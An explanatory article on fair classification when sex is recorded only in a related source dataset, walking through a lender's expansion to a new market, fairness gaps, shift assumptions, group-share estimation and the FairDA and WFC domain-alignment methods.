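# Fair classification when sensitive attributes are recorded only in a related source domain

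## The problem: group membership known in one dataset and missing in another

Fair classification is a field of machine learning that studies how to build models that sort people into categories, such as likely and unlikely to repay a loan, without treating groups such as women and men unequally. Most of its methods need a record of who belongs to which group. Many organisations have no such record for the people they make decisions about, but a related dataset sometimes records group membership. Since about 2019, researchers have been working out how to use that related dataset.

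A lender may have years of data from one country, including each borrower's sex, and then open in a second country where it does not record sex, perhaps because the law forbids it. The lender wants the model that scores applicants in the second country to be fair to women and men, but everything it knows about how sex relates to income or repayment comes from the first.

The example resembles a real case. In *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, Coston, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019) ran experiments on data modelled on those of a commercial lender in East Africa that grants loans over mobile phones and was expanding from one country to another. They also suggest that employers who cannot ask applicants about gender could audit their hiring with the American Community Survey, a public dataset that records gender.

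### What the lender has in each market

In the usual notation, X is a person's features (income, past loans, phone use), A is the sensitive attribute (here, sex), and Y is the true outcome, with Y = 1 if the person repays. A hat marks a prediction, so Ŷ is the classifier's decision and Â is a guess at the person's sex. The old market is the source domain and the new market the target domain.

The source dataset contains (X, A, Y) for every past borrower. The target dataset never contains A. On the day the lender opens, the target contains only X, taken from loan applications. Once the first loans have fallen due, it also contains Y for the people who borrowed. Researchers often call such a target "unlabelled", but this can mean that Y, A or both are missing, so it is safer to list the variables the target contains.

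Liang, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose FairDA in *Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation*. Their motivating example is a lender that needs a credit model for a new market but knows gender only in its existing one. In *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) present Wasserstein Fair Classification (WFC) for texts such as short biographies and tweets. Coston and colleagues developed prevalence-constrained covariate shift (PCCS).

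| Method | Uses from the source | Uses from the target |
|---|---|---|
| FairDA | X, A | X, Y |
| WFC | X, A | X, Y |
| PCCS | X, A, Y | X |

Liang and colleagues list Y among the source variables, but no term in FairDA's training objective uses it. In practice, our lender could apply PCCS on opening day but would need repayment records from the new country before it could apply FairDA or WFC.

Some papers with similar titles solve different problems. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) deals with a target domain that records the sensitive attribute A but not the label Y, and *Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift* (2023) assumes that A is available in both domains.

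### Measuring fairness

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man)|

For the lender, a positive prediction is an approval. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among people whose true outcome is positive:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = 1)|

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the second criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. In their loan example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to.

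Suppose the first 300 applicants in the new market are as follows. The counts are invented, and they include whether refused applicants would have repaid, which no lender fully knows.

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Would repay | 80 | 140 | 220 |
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 112 | 160 |
| Would not repay | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Would not repay, approved | 2 | 12 | 14 |
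| All approved | 50 | 124 | 174 |

The lender approves 50 of 100 women (50%) and 124 of 200 men (62%), so the demographic parity gap is 12 percentage points. Among those who would repay, it approves 48 of 80 women (60%) and 112 of 140 men (80%), so the equal opportunity gap is 20 points.

A lender can close the demographic parity gap without changing the equal opportunity gap. The lender in our example could do this by approving 12 more women, all from the 18 refused women who would not repay. Both approval rates would then be 62%, but the creditworthy women it had turned away would still be refused. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason, and also because it can rule out a perfect classifier. A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would accept 80% of the women and 70% of the men. Its equal opportunity gap would be zero, but its demographic parity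 gap would be 10 points. However, demographic parity does not require Y, which matters when the target holds only X.

Papers sometimes use the same name for different measures, so readers who compare them need to check the definitions. Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, define "equality of opportunity" by false positive rates, the rates of positive predictions among people whose true outcome is negative. In the table, that rate is 10% for women (2 of 20) and 20% for men (12 of 60), so the gap is 10 points, compared with 20 under Hardt's definition. Leteno and colleagues first define both measures by comparing each group with the whole population. The overall approval rate is 58%, so on their version of demographic parity women are at −8 points and men at +4. Coston and colleagues mostly compare groups' average scores, before any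 threshold is applied to make decisions.

### Why it is not enough to leave sex out

Deleting A from the inputs does not make a classifier fair, because other features carry much of the same information, a problem known as redundant encoding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) gives the example of a Facebook profile, where months of online activity would almost surely reveal that someone is gay even if the fields for sex and for interest in men or women were removed.

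Credit datasets vary in how much they reveal about sex. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) tried to predict gender from the other features of 30,000 Taiwanese credit records and reached an AUC of up to 0.65. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The signal is therefore weak, and the credit models in the same study had demographic parity gaps close to zero. The study gives evidence that the other features leak some information about gender, but not that the credit models treated women worse.

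Better evidence of harm comes from work on models that cannot tell women from men. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* gives an example in which a woman with three years of work experience is as good a risk as a man with five, while a man with three falls below the lender's threshold. A model without gender must give everyone with three years the same prediction, and that prediction resembles a man's because around 80% of past borrowers are men. The lender therefore rejects the woman and loses a good customer. The study behind the article, *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, simulated different legal regimes on data from a global online lender. Barring gender from the models raised discrimination nearly 2.8 times, measured by comparing the share of approvals in each group that were correct.

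Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found a similar pattern in about 80,000 real loans from a US platform. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women were paying more than their risk warranted. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same features, without race or gender. It slightly overestimated women's risk of default. A second model that included both attributes removed the error, although its AUC was 0.667 against 0.665, so a lender watching only overall accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a problem. (The platform could not collect gender, and Coots and colleagues had to work with estimates from first names.)

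Debiasing therefore usually needs A, at least during training. In the new market, the lender has only the right-hand column of the table of applicants. It knows that it approved 174 people, but it cannot compute either gap or tell whether a change to the model makes the gap smaller or larger. A training procedure that penalises the gap has the same difficulty. So does adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to recover A from the classifier's internal representation of each person and trains the classifier to prevent this. Without the true A, the second network's predictions cannot be checked. Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model alone and set a separate approval threshold for each group, which requires A both when they choose the thresholds and when they apply them. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for incomplete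 group data, reports that most debiasing techniques assume complete records.

### Borrowing from a related dataset

Domain adaptation methods train a model in one domain and adapt it for use in another. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, ask whether data on adults can help train a system that diagnoses heart disease in infants. They also describe a hospital that buys a new MRI scanner. The scanner's images differ from those of older machines, so a system trained on the old images performs poorly on the new ones, and labelling a new set by hand takes time and money. In these standard cases the target lacks Y, whereas our lender's target lacks A and may lack Y too.

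A fair classifier trained in the old market might also be fair in the new one, but there is no guarantee. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), another survey, warns that a model with fair predictions in the source may lose that property when the demographic make-up changes. Early experiments gave conflicting results, even on the same census dataset. Schumann and colleagues cite one study in which fairness carried over to new tasks and another in which it fell as accuracy in the new domain rose.

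Whether the old market's data can help depends on what differs between the markets. Two kinds of difference matter most:

- Covariate shift means that the distribution of features differs, while the probability of the predicted variable given the features stays the same. Applicants in the new country may be younger and poorer, but a person with a given age, income and borrowing history is as likely to repay as in the old country.
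- Attribute shift means that group proportions differ, while the distribution of features within each group stays the same. Women may be a third of borrowers in the old country and half in the new, but the women in both countries have similar incomes and histories, and so do the men.

The first definition does not specify which variable the model predicts, and the methods differ on this. Coston and colleagues predict repayment and assume that P(Y | X) stays the same. Leteno and colleagues apply the assumption to the sensitive attribute, so P(A | X) must stay the same, and someone with given features must be as likely to be a woman in one country as in the other. Liang and colleagues analyse FairDA under attribute shift. Attribute shift is a special case of what *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls prior probability shift, with sex as the predicted class.

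### Two routes from source to target

One approach is to predict A. The lender trains an attribute predictor on the old market, where it knows everyone's sex, and runs it on the new market to get a prediction Â for each person. It then debiases the credit model as if Â were the true attribute. FairDA and WFC both do this, and can also adjust the attribute predictor to work better on the new market's data. Leteno and colleagues call their predictor the "demonic model".

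The INSEAD study tested a simpler, related idea. It imputed applicants' gender with up to 91% accuracy and used the guesses as an input to the loan decision, which cut discrimination by almost 70%. That is encouraging, but the study simulated its legal regimes on a single lender's data, so it did not test how well a predictor trained in one country would work in another. Wrong guesses can also harm applicants. A creditworthy woman with three years of experience loses the loan if the model takes her for a man.

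The other approach transfers the fairness constraint without predicting anyone's sex, so it avoids errors from an attribute predictor. PCCS weights the borrowers in the old market so that, as a group, they resemble the applicants in the new market and the repayment rates of women and men are closer together. The lender trains its credit model on the weighted records and applies it in the new country. But the constraint was imposed on borrowers in the old market, and the lender has no direct way to check that the result holds among applicants in the new one.

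Both routes start from real records of A, unlike methods that use no group data. One such method, adversarial reweighting, uses a second network to search for regions of the data where the classifier does badly, then gives those cases more weight in training. This is meant to raise accuracy for whichever group fares worst, without knowing what the groups are. Wang and colleagues point out that the "worst-off group" found this way may consist mainly of cases the model happened to misclassify, including outliers, and so may have nothing to do with sex.

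Other methods rely on expert judgement. In *Fair Classification under Covariate Shift and Missing Protected Attribute* (2022), the target dataset contains only the features X, and experts choose as proxies those they believe correlate strongly with the missing attribute. A lender with no data from an old market might have to use this approach, but one with thousands of records of loans to women and men can estimate the correlation instead, provided that it still holds in the new country.

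## What must stay the same between the two domains

The old market's data record how sex relates to income, phone use and repayment there, but on their own they establish nothing certain about women and men in the new market. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* by constructing two target populations that an organisation without sensitive attributes could not tell apart. The organisation's classifier has an equal opportunity gap of zero in one population and the largest possible gap in the other.

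### Identical data, opposite answers

Take the 300 applicants from the earlier table, and suppose the lender somehow learns who would repay. Of the 220 who would, it approves 160 and refuses 60. It does not know anyone's sex, so both of these versions of the new market fit its records:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (160) | 80 women, 80 men | 160 men |
| Would repay, refused (60) | 30 women, 30 men | 60 women |
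| Approval rate, creditworthy women | 73% | 0% |
| Approval rate, creditworthy men | 73% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 points | 100 points |

Every applicant has the same features and the same outcome in both versions, so the lender would train the same credit model in both. An attribute predictor from the old market uses only X, so its guesses would also be the same. The lender would therefore calculate the same gap from those guesses in both versions, but the true gaps are 0 and 100, so the estimate must be wrong in at least one.

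More applicants would not help, because the link between X and A in the new market would still be missing. As printed, the proposition also includes the condition that the two populations share the joint distribution of X and A, but the construction in the proof does not ensure this. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that the lender needs either further assumptions or some records that contain X, Y and A together. They then analyse the case where both datasets come from the same population. A lender with two different populations has to assume something about what they share.

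### Two assumptions about the attribute

The joint distribution of features and attribute factors in two ways:

P(X, A) = P(A | X) × P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A)

Covariate shift, which Leteno and colleagues assume for WFC, holds P(A | X) fixed. Attribute shift, which Liang and colleagues assume for FairDA, holds P(X | A) fixed. (Outside fairness research, attribute shift usually goes by the name "label shift". Changes in repayment rates are a separate matter, which mainly affects methods that transfer the fairness constraint.)

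Which assumption is more plausible depends on why the markets differ. Suppose the lender advertises only to salaried workers in the new country. People then enter the data because of their features, and a salaried worker with a given income may be as likely to be a woman as before, as the covariate shift assumption requires. If the lender instead signs up a women's savings association whose members resemble its earlier female customers, the result is attribute shift.

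Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give a medical example of label shift. During an outbreak, pneumonia causes the same symptoms as before, but a patient with a cough is now more likely to have pneumonia. They associate label shift with predicting causes from effects, and covariate shift with predicting effects from causes. By that rule, attribute shift seems the more natural assumption for sex, since a person's income does not determine their sex. But the rule helps only if the effects are the same in both places, and being a woman may affect income or phone ownership differently in two countries.

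The two assumptions rarely hold together. Bayes' rule, written as odds for a person with features x, shows why:

P(A = 1 | x) / P(A = 0 | x) = [P(x | A = 1) / P(x | A = 0)] × [P(A = 1) / P(A = 0)]

Under attribute shift, the first ratio on the right stays the same and the second changes, so the odds on the left must change, which violates covariate shift. If the group proportions do not change, both conditionals can stay the same, but then the joint distribution of X and A has not shifted. The other exception is when the features separate the groups perfectly. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes an example in which the two groups' features occupy separate ranges, so a change in proportions satisfies both definitions. A form that lists people as "husband" or "wife" comes close to this, but it also nearly reveals each person's sex, so a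 lender with such a form would have little need for a transfer method.

Leteno and colleagues also describe the sensitive attribute's distribution as similar in the two domains. Covariate shift alone does not require this, because the share of women can rise if the new market has more people with features typical of women.

### What happens when the proportions change

Suppose 80% of women and 20% of men have some feature, in both markets. Half of the people in the old market are women, compared with one-fifth in the new market. Per 1,000 people:

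| | Old market | New market |
|---|---|---|
| Women with the feature | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Men with the feature | 100 of 500 | 160 of 800 |
| Everyone with the feature | 500 | 320 |
| Probability that a person with the feature is a woman | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability that a person without it is a woman | 0.2 | 0.06 |

An attribute predictor trained in the old market learns that a person with the feature has a 0.8 probability of being a woman. In the new market it labels all 320 people with the feature as women, although half of them are men. If the lender averages the predicted probabilities instead, it estimates 392 women per 1,000 people when there are 200. More data from the old market would not fix this, because it would only make the estimate of the old market's probability more precise. Domain alignment does not solve the problem either, and can make it worse when group proportions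 differ.

Now suppose that covariate shift holds. The lender still observes 320 people in 1,000 with the feature, but the old 0.8 and 0.2 are now correct and there are 392 women. If the lender approved everyone with the feature, the approval rates under attribute shift would be 80% for women and 20% for men, a demographic parity gap of 60 points. Under covariate shift they would be 65.3% and 10.5%, a gap of 54.8 points, and the lender cannot tell from its records which is right.

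Under attribute shift, women have the same distribution of features in both markets, and so do men, so any fixed rule based on X approves the same fraction of each group in both places. This follows from a lemma that Lipton and colleagues prove for classifiers in general. The lender could therefore measure its new credit model's demographic parity gap in the new market by running the model on its old customers, whose sex it knows, without predicting anyone's sex in the new market. Liang and colleagues do not discuss this shortcut, but it works whenever their assumption holds exactly.

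Estimating the equal opportunity gap requires more under either assumption, because the gap also depends on how sex relates to repayment among people with the same features. The lender would need the assumption to hold specifically among people who repay.

### Estimating the target's group proportions

If attribute shift holds, the lender can work out the share of women in the new market, p, from the features alone. The share of people with the feature must be 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p). The lender observes 0.32, so p = 0.2.

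With many features, a single p will rarely reproduce every average exactly. Liang and colleagues take the average encoded features of each group in the source and look for the proportions whose blend comes closest to the target's average:

minimise ‖Mp − μ‖²

Here M holds the source averages for the two groups, μ is the target average, and p is now the pair of target proportions. Their printed formula has the source's proportions in place of p, but the lender already knows those. They update the estimate as the model trains.

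The same approach works for any function of the features, as *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explains, so the lender can use the output of its attribute predictor. Lipton and colleagues do this. On source data, the lender measures how often the predictor labels women as women (the true positive rate, tpr) and men as women (the false positive rate, fpr). If the predictor labels a share q of the target as women, then:

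p = (q − fpr) / (tpr − fpr)

In the example, this is (0.32 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.2 again. The predictor can be biased or inaccurate, provided the two rates differ, but the closer they are, the noisier the estimate. An error of one point in q moves p by 1.7 points when the rates are 80% and 20%, and by 10 points when they are 55% and 45%.

Once the lender has the proportions, it can correct the predictor by weighting each source record by p_target(A) / p_source(A), which is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for women and 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for men. Liang and colleagues show that this weighting turns the average error in the source into the average error in the target. Among old customers with the feature, the 400 women now count as 160 and the 100 men also count as 160, so the predictor learns the correct probability of 0.5.

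The lender can also leave the predictor as it is and correct its outputs. SLD, a method named after its inventors' initials, averages the predicted probabilities to estimate the share of women, adjusts each prediction to fit that share, and repeats both steps until the estimate settles. In the example, the estimate starts at 39%, falls to about 33% and then 28%, and settles at 20%.

All of these calculations use group averages, error rates or predicted probabilities from the old market. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, instead estimate the error rates on the target itself. They run three attribute predictors and count how often each combination of predictions occurs. If each predictor is informative and the three make independent errors given a person's true group, the counts determine both the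 group proportions and the error rates. Independence is doubtful when all three predictors are trained on the same customers from the old market, since they might all misclassify a man with unusual phone use.

### Measuring gaps from group shares

Estimating the share of each group in a set of people, as opposed to labelling each person, is called quantification. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, point out that group shares are all the lender needs to calculate a fairness gap:

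P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(A = woman | Ŷ = 1) × P(Ŷ = 1) / P(A = woman)

In the original table of 300 applicants, women are 50 of the 174 people approved (28.7%) and a third of all applicants. The lender approves 58% overall, so its approval rate for women is 0.287 × 0.58 / 0.333, or 50%. It already knows the 58% and has to estimate only the two shares. The equal opportunity gap is calculated the same way among people who would repay, except that the lender never learns which refused applicants would have repaid.

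Fabris and colleagues start with a small auxiliary dataset that records A. They run the finished classifier on it, split the people by whether their prediction is positive or negative, and train a separate quantifier on each group. They then apply each quantifier to the matching group in the target.

The test used samples in which one group's share of the positive or negative predictions ranged from 0 to 100%. In the census data, the demographic parity gap was about 30 points in the auxiliary set but ranged from −70 to 90 points in the target set, so the auxiliary gap would have been a very poor estimate of the target gap. This setting assumes less than strict attribute shift, because the distribution of features within each group has to stay the same only among people who received the same prediction.

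The table gives the average error in the estimated gap, in percentage points, for US census records and for 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers. Sex is the sensitive attribute in both. The columns without a shift come from a separate experiment that varied the size of the auxiliary dataset.

| Method | Census, shares shifted | Credit cards, shares shifted | Census, no shift | Credit cards, no shift |
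|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count predicted labels | 38.2 | 34.5 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average predicted probabilities | 29.9 | 32.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Count, corrected with tpr and fpr | 10.3 | 34.1 | 8.3 | 33.7 |
| SLD | 5.5 | 19.0 | 2.5 | 5.3 |

SLD did best when the shares shifted, but the credit card results should worry our lender. SLD came within 10 points of the true gap in 85% of trials on the census data but in only 33% on the credit card data, where the other features are much weaker predictors of sex. The tpr and fpr correction hardly helped on the credit card data, as expected when the two rates are close together. When nothing had shifted, every correction did worse than averaging the probabilities.

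A method can estimate the shares well even when it labels individuals poorly. One method, which applies the true and false positive rate correction to average probabilities, had an error of 6.1 points on the shifted census data. Its labels for individuals were no better than the uncorrected classifier's, and sometimes worse than chance, because the correction adjusts the total without identifying which individuals were mislabelled.

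A lender using quantification must still decide which kind of shift to assume. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, notes that averaged probabilities are accurate under covariate shift if the classifier is well calibrated, while corrected counts are designed for label shift. In the 1,000-person example, averaging gives 39.2% women, which is right under covariate shift, and correcting gives 20%, which is right under label shift. González and colleagues tested six quantification methods under several kinds of shift and found that none worked well under all of them.

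### What the lender can check

Covariate shift is almost impossible to refute from the target's features, because any change in P(X) is compatible with it. Leteno and colleagues give an upper bound on the attribute predictor's error rate in the target, with three terms:

source error + ½ × (divergence between the domains' features) + λ

The lender can measure the source error and estimate the divergence, but calculating λ requires target attributes. The term λ is the lowest combined error that a single predictor can achieve across both domains. If people with the same features are much more likely to be women in one country than in the other, λ increases, and the lender cannot measure the increase.

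Attribute shift assumes more about the features, so the lender is more likely to catch a violation. The new market must look like a mix of the old market's women and men. If 90% of new applicants had the feature, no mix of 80% and 20% could produce that, and the assumption would be false. Different features should also imply the same proportion of women. Suppose that 60% of women and 30% of men in the old market have a second feature. If the first feature implies that 20% of new applicants are women, 36% of new applicants should have the second. If 48% have it instead, the second feature implies that 60% are women, which contradicts the first.

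Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because the distributions of X for women and for men may both have changed in ways that don't show in their mixture. González and colleagues say it is hard to verify in practice that P(X | A) is unchanged.

A lender that assumes attribute shift can at least test whether the group proportions have changed. Lipton and colleagues prove that, if the predictor can tell the groups apart, the distribution of the labels it predicts differs between the domains exactly when the group proportions do. The lender can check on source data whether the predictor tells the groups apart. If attribute shift is false, a change in the distribution of predicted labels may have another cause.

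An outside statistic can be more informative than any of these tests. If a survey of comparable borrowers in the new country found that 20% were women, the example would fit attribute shift and contradict covariate shift. A figure of 39% would do the reverse. The lender could also train the attribute predictor in some regions of the old market and test it in others. If the predictor fails in those other regions, the lender has little reason to trust it in the new country.

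### People who resemble nobody in the source

Under covariate shift, P(A | X) is the same in both domains for every possible applicant, but the lender can estimate it only for the kinds of people it has data on. If the old market had no customers over 60, the predictor has to extrapolate to them. The formal condition is absolute continuity, which requires that any features that can occur in the target can also occur in the source.

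Some published experiments fit this condition poorly. For one pair of domains, Liang and colleagues split COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, by age. The source has 881 people under 24 and the target has 4,397 people aged 24 or over, so their ages do not overlap. The split is also hard to reconcile with the attribute shift in their theory, because if age is one of the features, its distribution among women cannot be the same in both domains.

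The lender can find the worst gaps in overlap without knowing anyone's sex by training a classifier to tell old customers from new applicants. Moreo describes this technique as a way to calculate weights for covariate shift. Applicants whom the classifier places in the new market with near certainty have few counterparts in the old one. The lender could ask a sample of them to state their sex voluntarily. It cannot confirm full overlap this way, because with hundreds of features almost everyone is unique in some respect.

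Under attribute shift, every group in the target must also appear in the source. If the attribute is ethnicity and the new country has an ethnic group that the old one lacks, the correction ratio for that group has a zero in its denominator. The predictor will assign the group's members to some other group, and the lender will need population statistics to notice the error.

### Attributes that change their meaning

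We have so far assumed that A means the same thing in both markets. If its meaning differs, P(A | X) and P(X | A) can both change. González and colleagues call this concept shift, and no correction for proportions will fix it.

Differences in how the two domains record the attribute are easy to miss because the column often has the same name in both. Leteno and colleagues use Moji, a dataset of tweets in which the attribute stands for ethnicity but records whether a tweet is in African American English or Standard American English. A predictor trained on it learns to recognise dialect. If the target classifier is supposed to be fair to Black and white users, the predictor will misclassify Black users who write in Standard American English, and this error won't show up in its accuracy on the source.

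The two domains can also differ in which categories they include. Fabris and colleagues kept only the defendants in COMPAS whose race was recorded as African-American or Caucasian, a common simplification, but a real target would include everyone else. It also matters who reported the attribute. They prefer people's own reports to labels that others assign, but some people decline to answer. They cite a field study in which 28% of patients were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race, with African-American patients less comfortable on average than white patients. If such patients leave the question blank, the group proportions in the source data will be wrong even before transfer.

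The lender cannot detect these problems from the features, so it has to compare the documentation: the wording of the question on each form, the allowed answers, who filled in the form and how many people left the question blank. If the old market's records came from identity documents and the new market's fairness rules refer to how people describe themselves, the lender would be transferring a different attribute from the one it needs.

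## Predicting the missing attribute in the target domain

The simplest way for the lender to fill in the missing column is to run the old market's attribute predictor unchanged on the new market, which is sometimes enough.

Leteno and colleagues predicted gender in Bios, a dataset of short online biographies labeled with each person's occupation. They trained one predictor on 8,640 synthetic sentences from a sentiment analysis dataset and another on 2,700 generated descriptions of people. On Bios, the first predictor was 98.1% accurate and the second 98.4%, compared with 99.0% for a predictor trained on 1% of Bios itself.

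Gender is easy to predict from English biographies because they are full of words like "she" and "his", which mean the same in every dataset. Credit records contain no such words, and in the Taiwanese data described earlier, the features separated women from men with an AUC of 0.65 at best. A lender's predictor therefore has to combine many weak clues, such as when people top up their phones, and any of these might relate to gender differently in another country. FairDA and WFC both address this with domain alignment, training the predictor on a representation in which people from the two markets look alike.

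### How FairDA aligns the two markets

The part of FairDA that predicts the attribute consists of three neural networks:

- The encoder, h₁, turns a person's features into a representation, which is a list of numbers.
- The attribute predictor, f_A, takes the representation and gives the probability that the person is a woman.
- The domain discriminator, f_d, takes the same representation and gives the probability that the person comes from the old market.

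Liang and colleagues train these networks with two losses. The attribute loss, L_A, covers only old customers, whose sex the lender knows. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that f_A gives to the person's true sex. The domain loss covers everyone:

L_d = −[average over old customers of log f_d(h₁(x))] − [average over new applicants of log(1 − f_d(h₁(x)))]

Both are cross-entropy losses, which are low when a network gives a high probability to the right answer. If the discriminator gives a person's true market a probability of 0.9, that person contributes a loss of 0.11 to the average. If it can't tell the markets apart and gives 0.5, the person contributes 0.69. The lender can calculate L_d without knowing anyone's sex, because it knows which market each record comes from.

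The combined objective is:

minimise over h₁ and f_A, maximise over f_d: L_A − αL_d

The discriminator affects only L_d, and maximising −αL_d is the same as minimising L_d, so the discriminator learns to tell the markets apart. The encoder is trained to reduce L_A and increase L_d, so that the representation keeps information about sex and loses information about the market.

The formulas above differ from the published ones only in writing L_d as a cross-entropy loss. Liang and colleagues define L_d without the minus signs, which makes it a log-likelihood, but they still subtract it in the combined objective. Taken literally, this would train the discriminator to make confident wrong predictions, which it could do by giving the same extreme prediction for everyone, whatever the encoder did. The journal version has the same sign. This is probably a slip in the notation, because their text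 describes a discriminator that learns to distinguish the domains, which is what the cross-entropy loss trains it to do.

One round of training then goes as follows:

1. Encode a batch of old customers and a batch of new applicants.
2. Adjust the discriminator to lower L_d on both batches.
3. Adjust the attribute predictor to lower L_A on the old customers.
4. Adjust the encoder to lower L_A − αL_d.

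After training, the lender encodes each new applicant and applies the attribute predictor to get Â = f_A(h₁(X)).

FairDA trains the fair credit model and the attribute predictor together, under one objective. The credit model depends on the predicted attribute Â, so Liang and colleagues prioritise training the predictor, though they do not specify a schedule. They use the RMSProp optimiser because the momentum terms in Adam, a common alternative, can make adversarial training unstable.

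The weight α controls how strongly the method aligns the markets. Liang and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 1 in one experiment and found that 0.001 to 0.1 worked relatively well, judging by the final classifier. They do not report the accuracy of Â for any of their six experiments. The evidence that alignment improved the attribute predictor is therefore indirect, and comes from the one experiment where they removed alignment and the final classifier was less fair.

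### Where the technique comes from

FairDA borrows this design from domain-adversarial training, which predicts ordinary outcome labels. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a convenient way to implement it, a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. The layer passes representations forward unchanged but multiplies the training signal coming back from the discriminator by a negative number. The signal that trains the discriminator to tell the domains apart therefore trains the encoder to make them harder to distinguish, so standard software can train all the networks together.

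*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) gives the fuller account. In one demonstration, the source data form two interlocking crescents, one for each class, with 150 points in each. The target is a new, unlabeled sample of the same crescents, rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network classified the source points accurately but misclassified some of the rotated ones, while the domain-adversarial network classified every point in both domains correctly. Importantly, each domain has equal numbers of points from the two classes.

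The discriminator can also measure how different the markets are. If it misclassifies a share ε of records that it did not see in training, an approximate distance between the domains is:

2(1 − 2ε)

This distance is 2 when the discriminator makes no mistakes and 0 when it does no better than chance. An error rate of 20% gives a distance of 1.2. A low distance is reassuring only if the discriminator is good enough. Ganin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee requires the discriminator to be at least as flexible as the label predictor, which here is the attribute predictor. A simpler discriminator might miss differences between the markets that still cause errors in the attribute predictor.

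### Wasserstein alignment in WFC

WFC replaces the discriminator with a measure of distance. When the two datasets differ substantially, Leteno and colleagues train the attribute predictor to minimise:

L_A + η W₁(Z_S, Z_T)

Z_S and Z_T are the representations of source and target texts, taken from the predictor's last hidden layer. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between them, and η plays the same role as α in FairDA. A pretrained language model with fixed weights first turns each text into numbers. After the attribute predictor is trained, its weights also stay fixed while WFC trains the fair classifier.

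The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the share of the distribution moved multiplied by how far it moves. Suppose the representation is a single number, with every old customer at 0 and every new applicant at 5. The whole distribution has to move 5 units, so the distance is 5. If the encoder shifts the new applicants to 2, the distance falls to 2.

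A discriminator would separate the markets almost perfectly at both positions. Its loss would be close to zero each time, so the encoder would get almost no signal that moving from 5 to 2 was an improvement. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) gives this as the main reason for preferring the Wasserstein distance, and WFC takes its alignment method from that paper. Ganin and colleagues also discuss the problem, but they point to a known fix that keeps the discriminator and trains the encoder on a different loss.

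Finding the cheapest way to move thousands of high-dimensional points is slow, so both groups of researchers estimate the distance with another neural network, the critic. This relies on a second formula for the same quantity:

W₁ = the maximum over f of [average of f over Z_S − average of f over Z_T]

The maximum is taken over every function f that is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between them. In the example, the best f falls by one for each unit from 0 to 5, so its averages in the two markets differ by 5. Without the limit on steepness, the difference could be arbitrarily large. The critic is a network trained to be the best f. The researchers alternate between training the critic to widen the difference and training the predictor's representation to narrow it.

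They limit the critic's slope in different ways. Shen and colleagues penalize any departure from a slope of one, measured at source points, target points and random points between them. In WFC, Leteno and colleagues keep each of the critic's weights between −0.01 and 0.01. Shen and colleagues avoid this older technique because it can waste much of the network's capacity, but Leteno and colleagues tested newer alternatives and got worse results. Clamping the weights limits the slope, but not specifically to one, so the critic estimates the distance only up to an unknown scale. A value of η that works with one critic may therefore be too large or too small for another.

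### Why alignment can fail even when it looks perfect

The case for alignment rests on the bound on target error from the previous section, which Ben-David and colleagues proved for classifiers in general. In symbols, for any predictor h:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_S and ε_T are error rates in the source and target. The divergence d is twice the largest difference, between the two markets, in how often any two predictors of the chosen type disagree. Let h* be the predictor with the lowest combined error across both markets, so that λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). The proof takes three steps:

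1. In the new market, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in the new market.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the old market plus ½d.
3. In the old market, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

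Adding these together gives the bound. (With finite samples there is one more term, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

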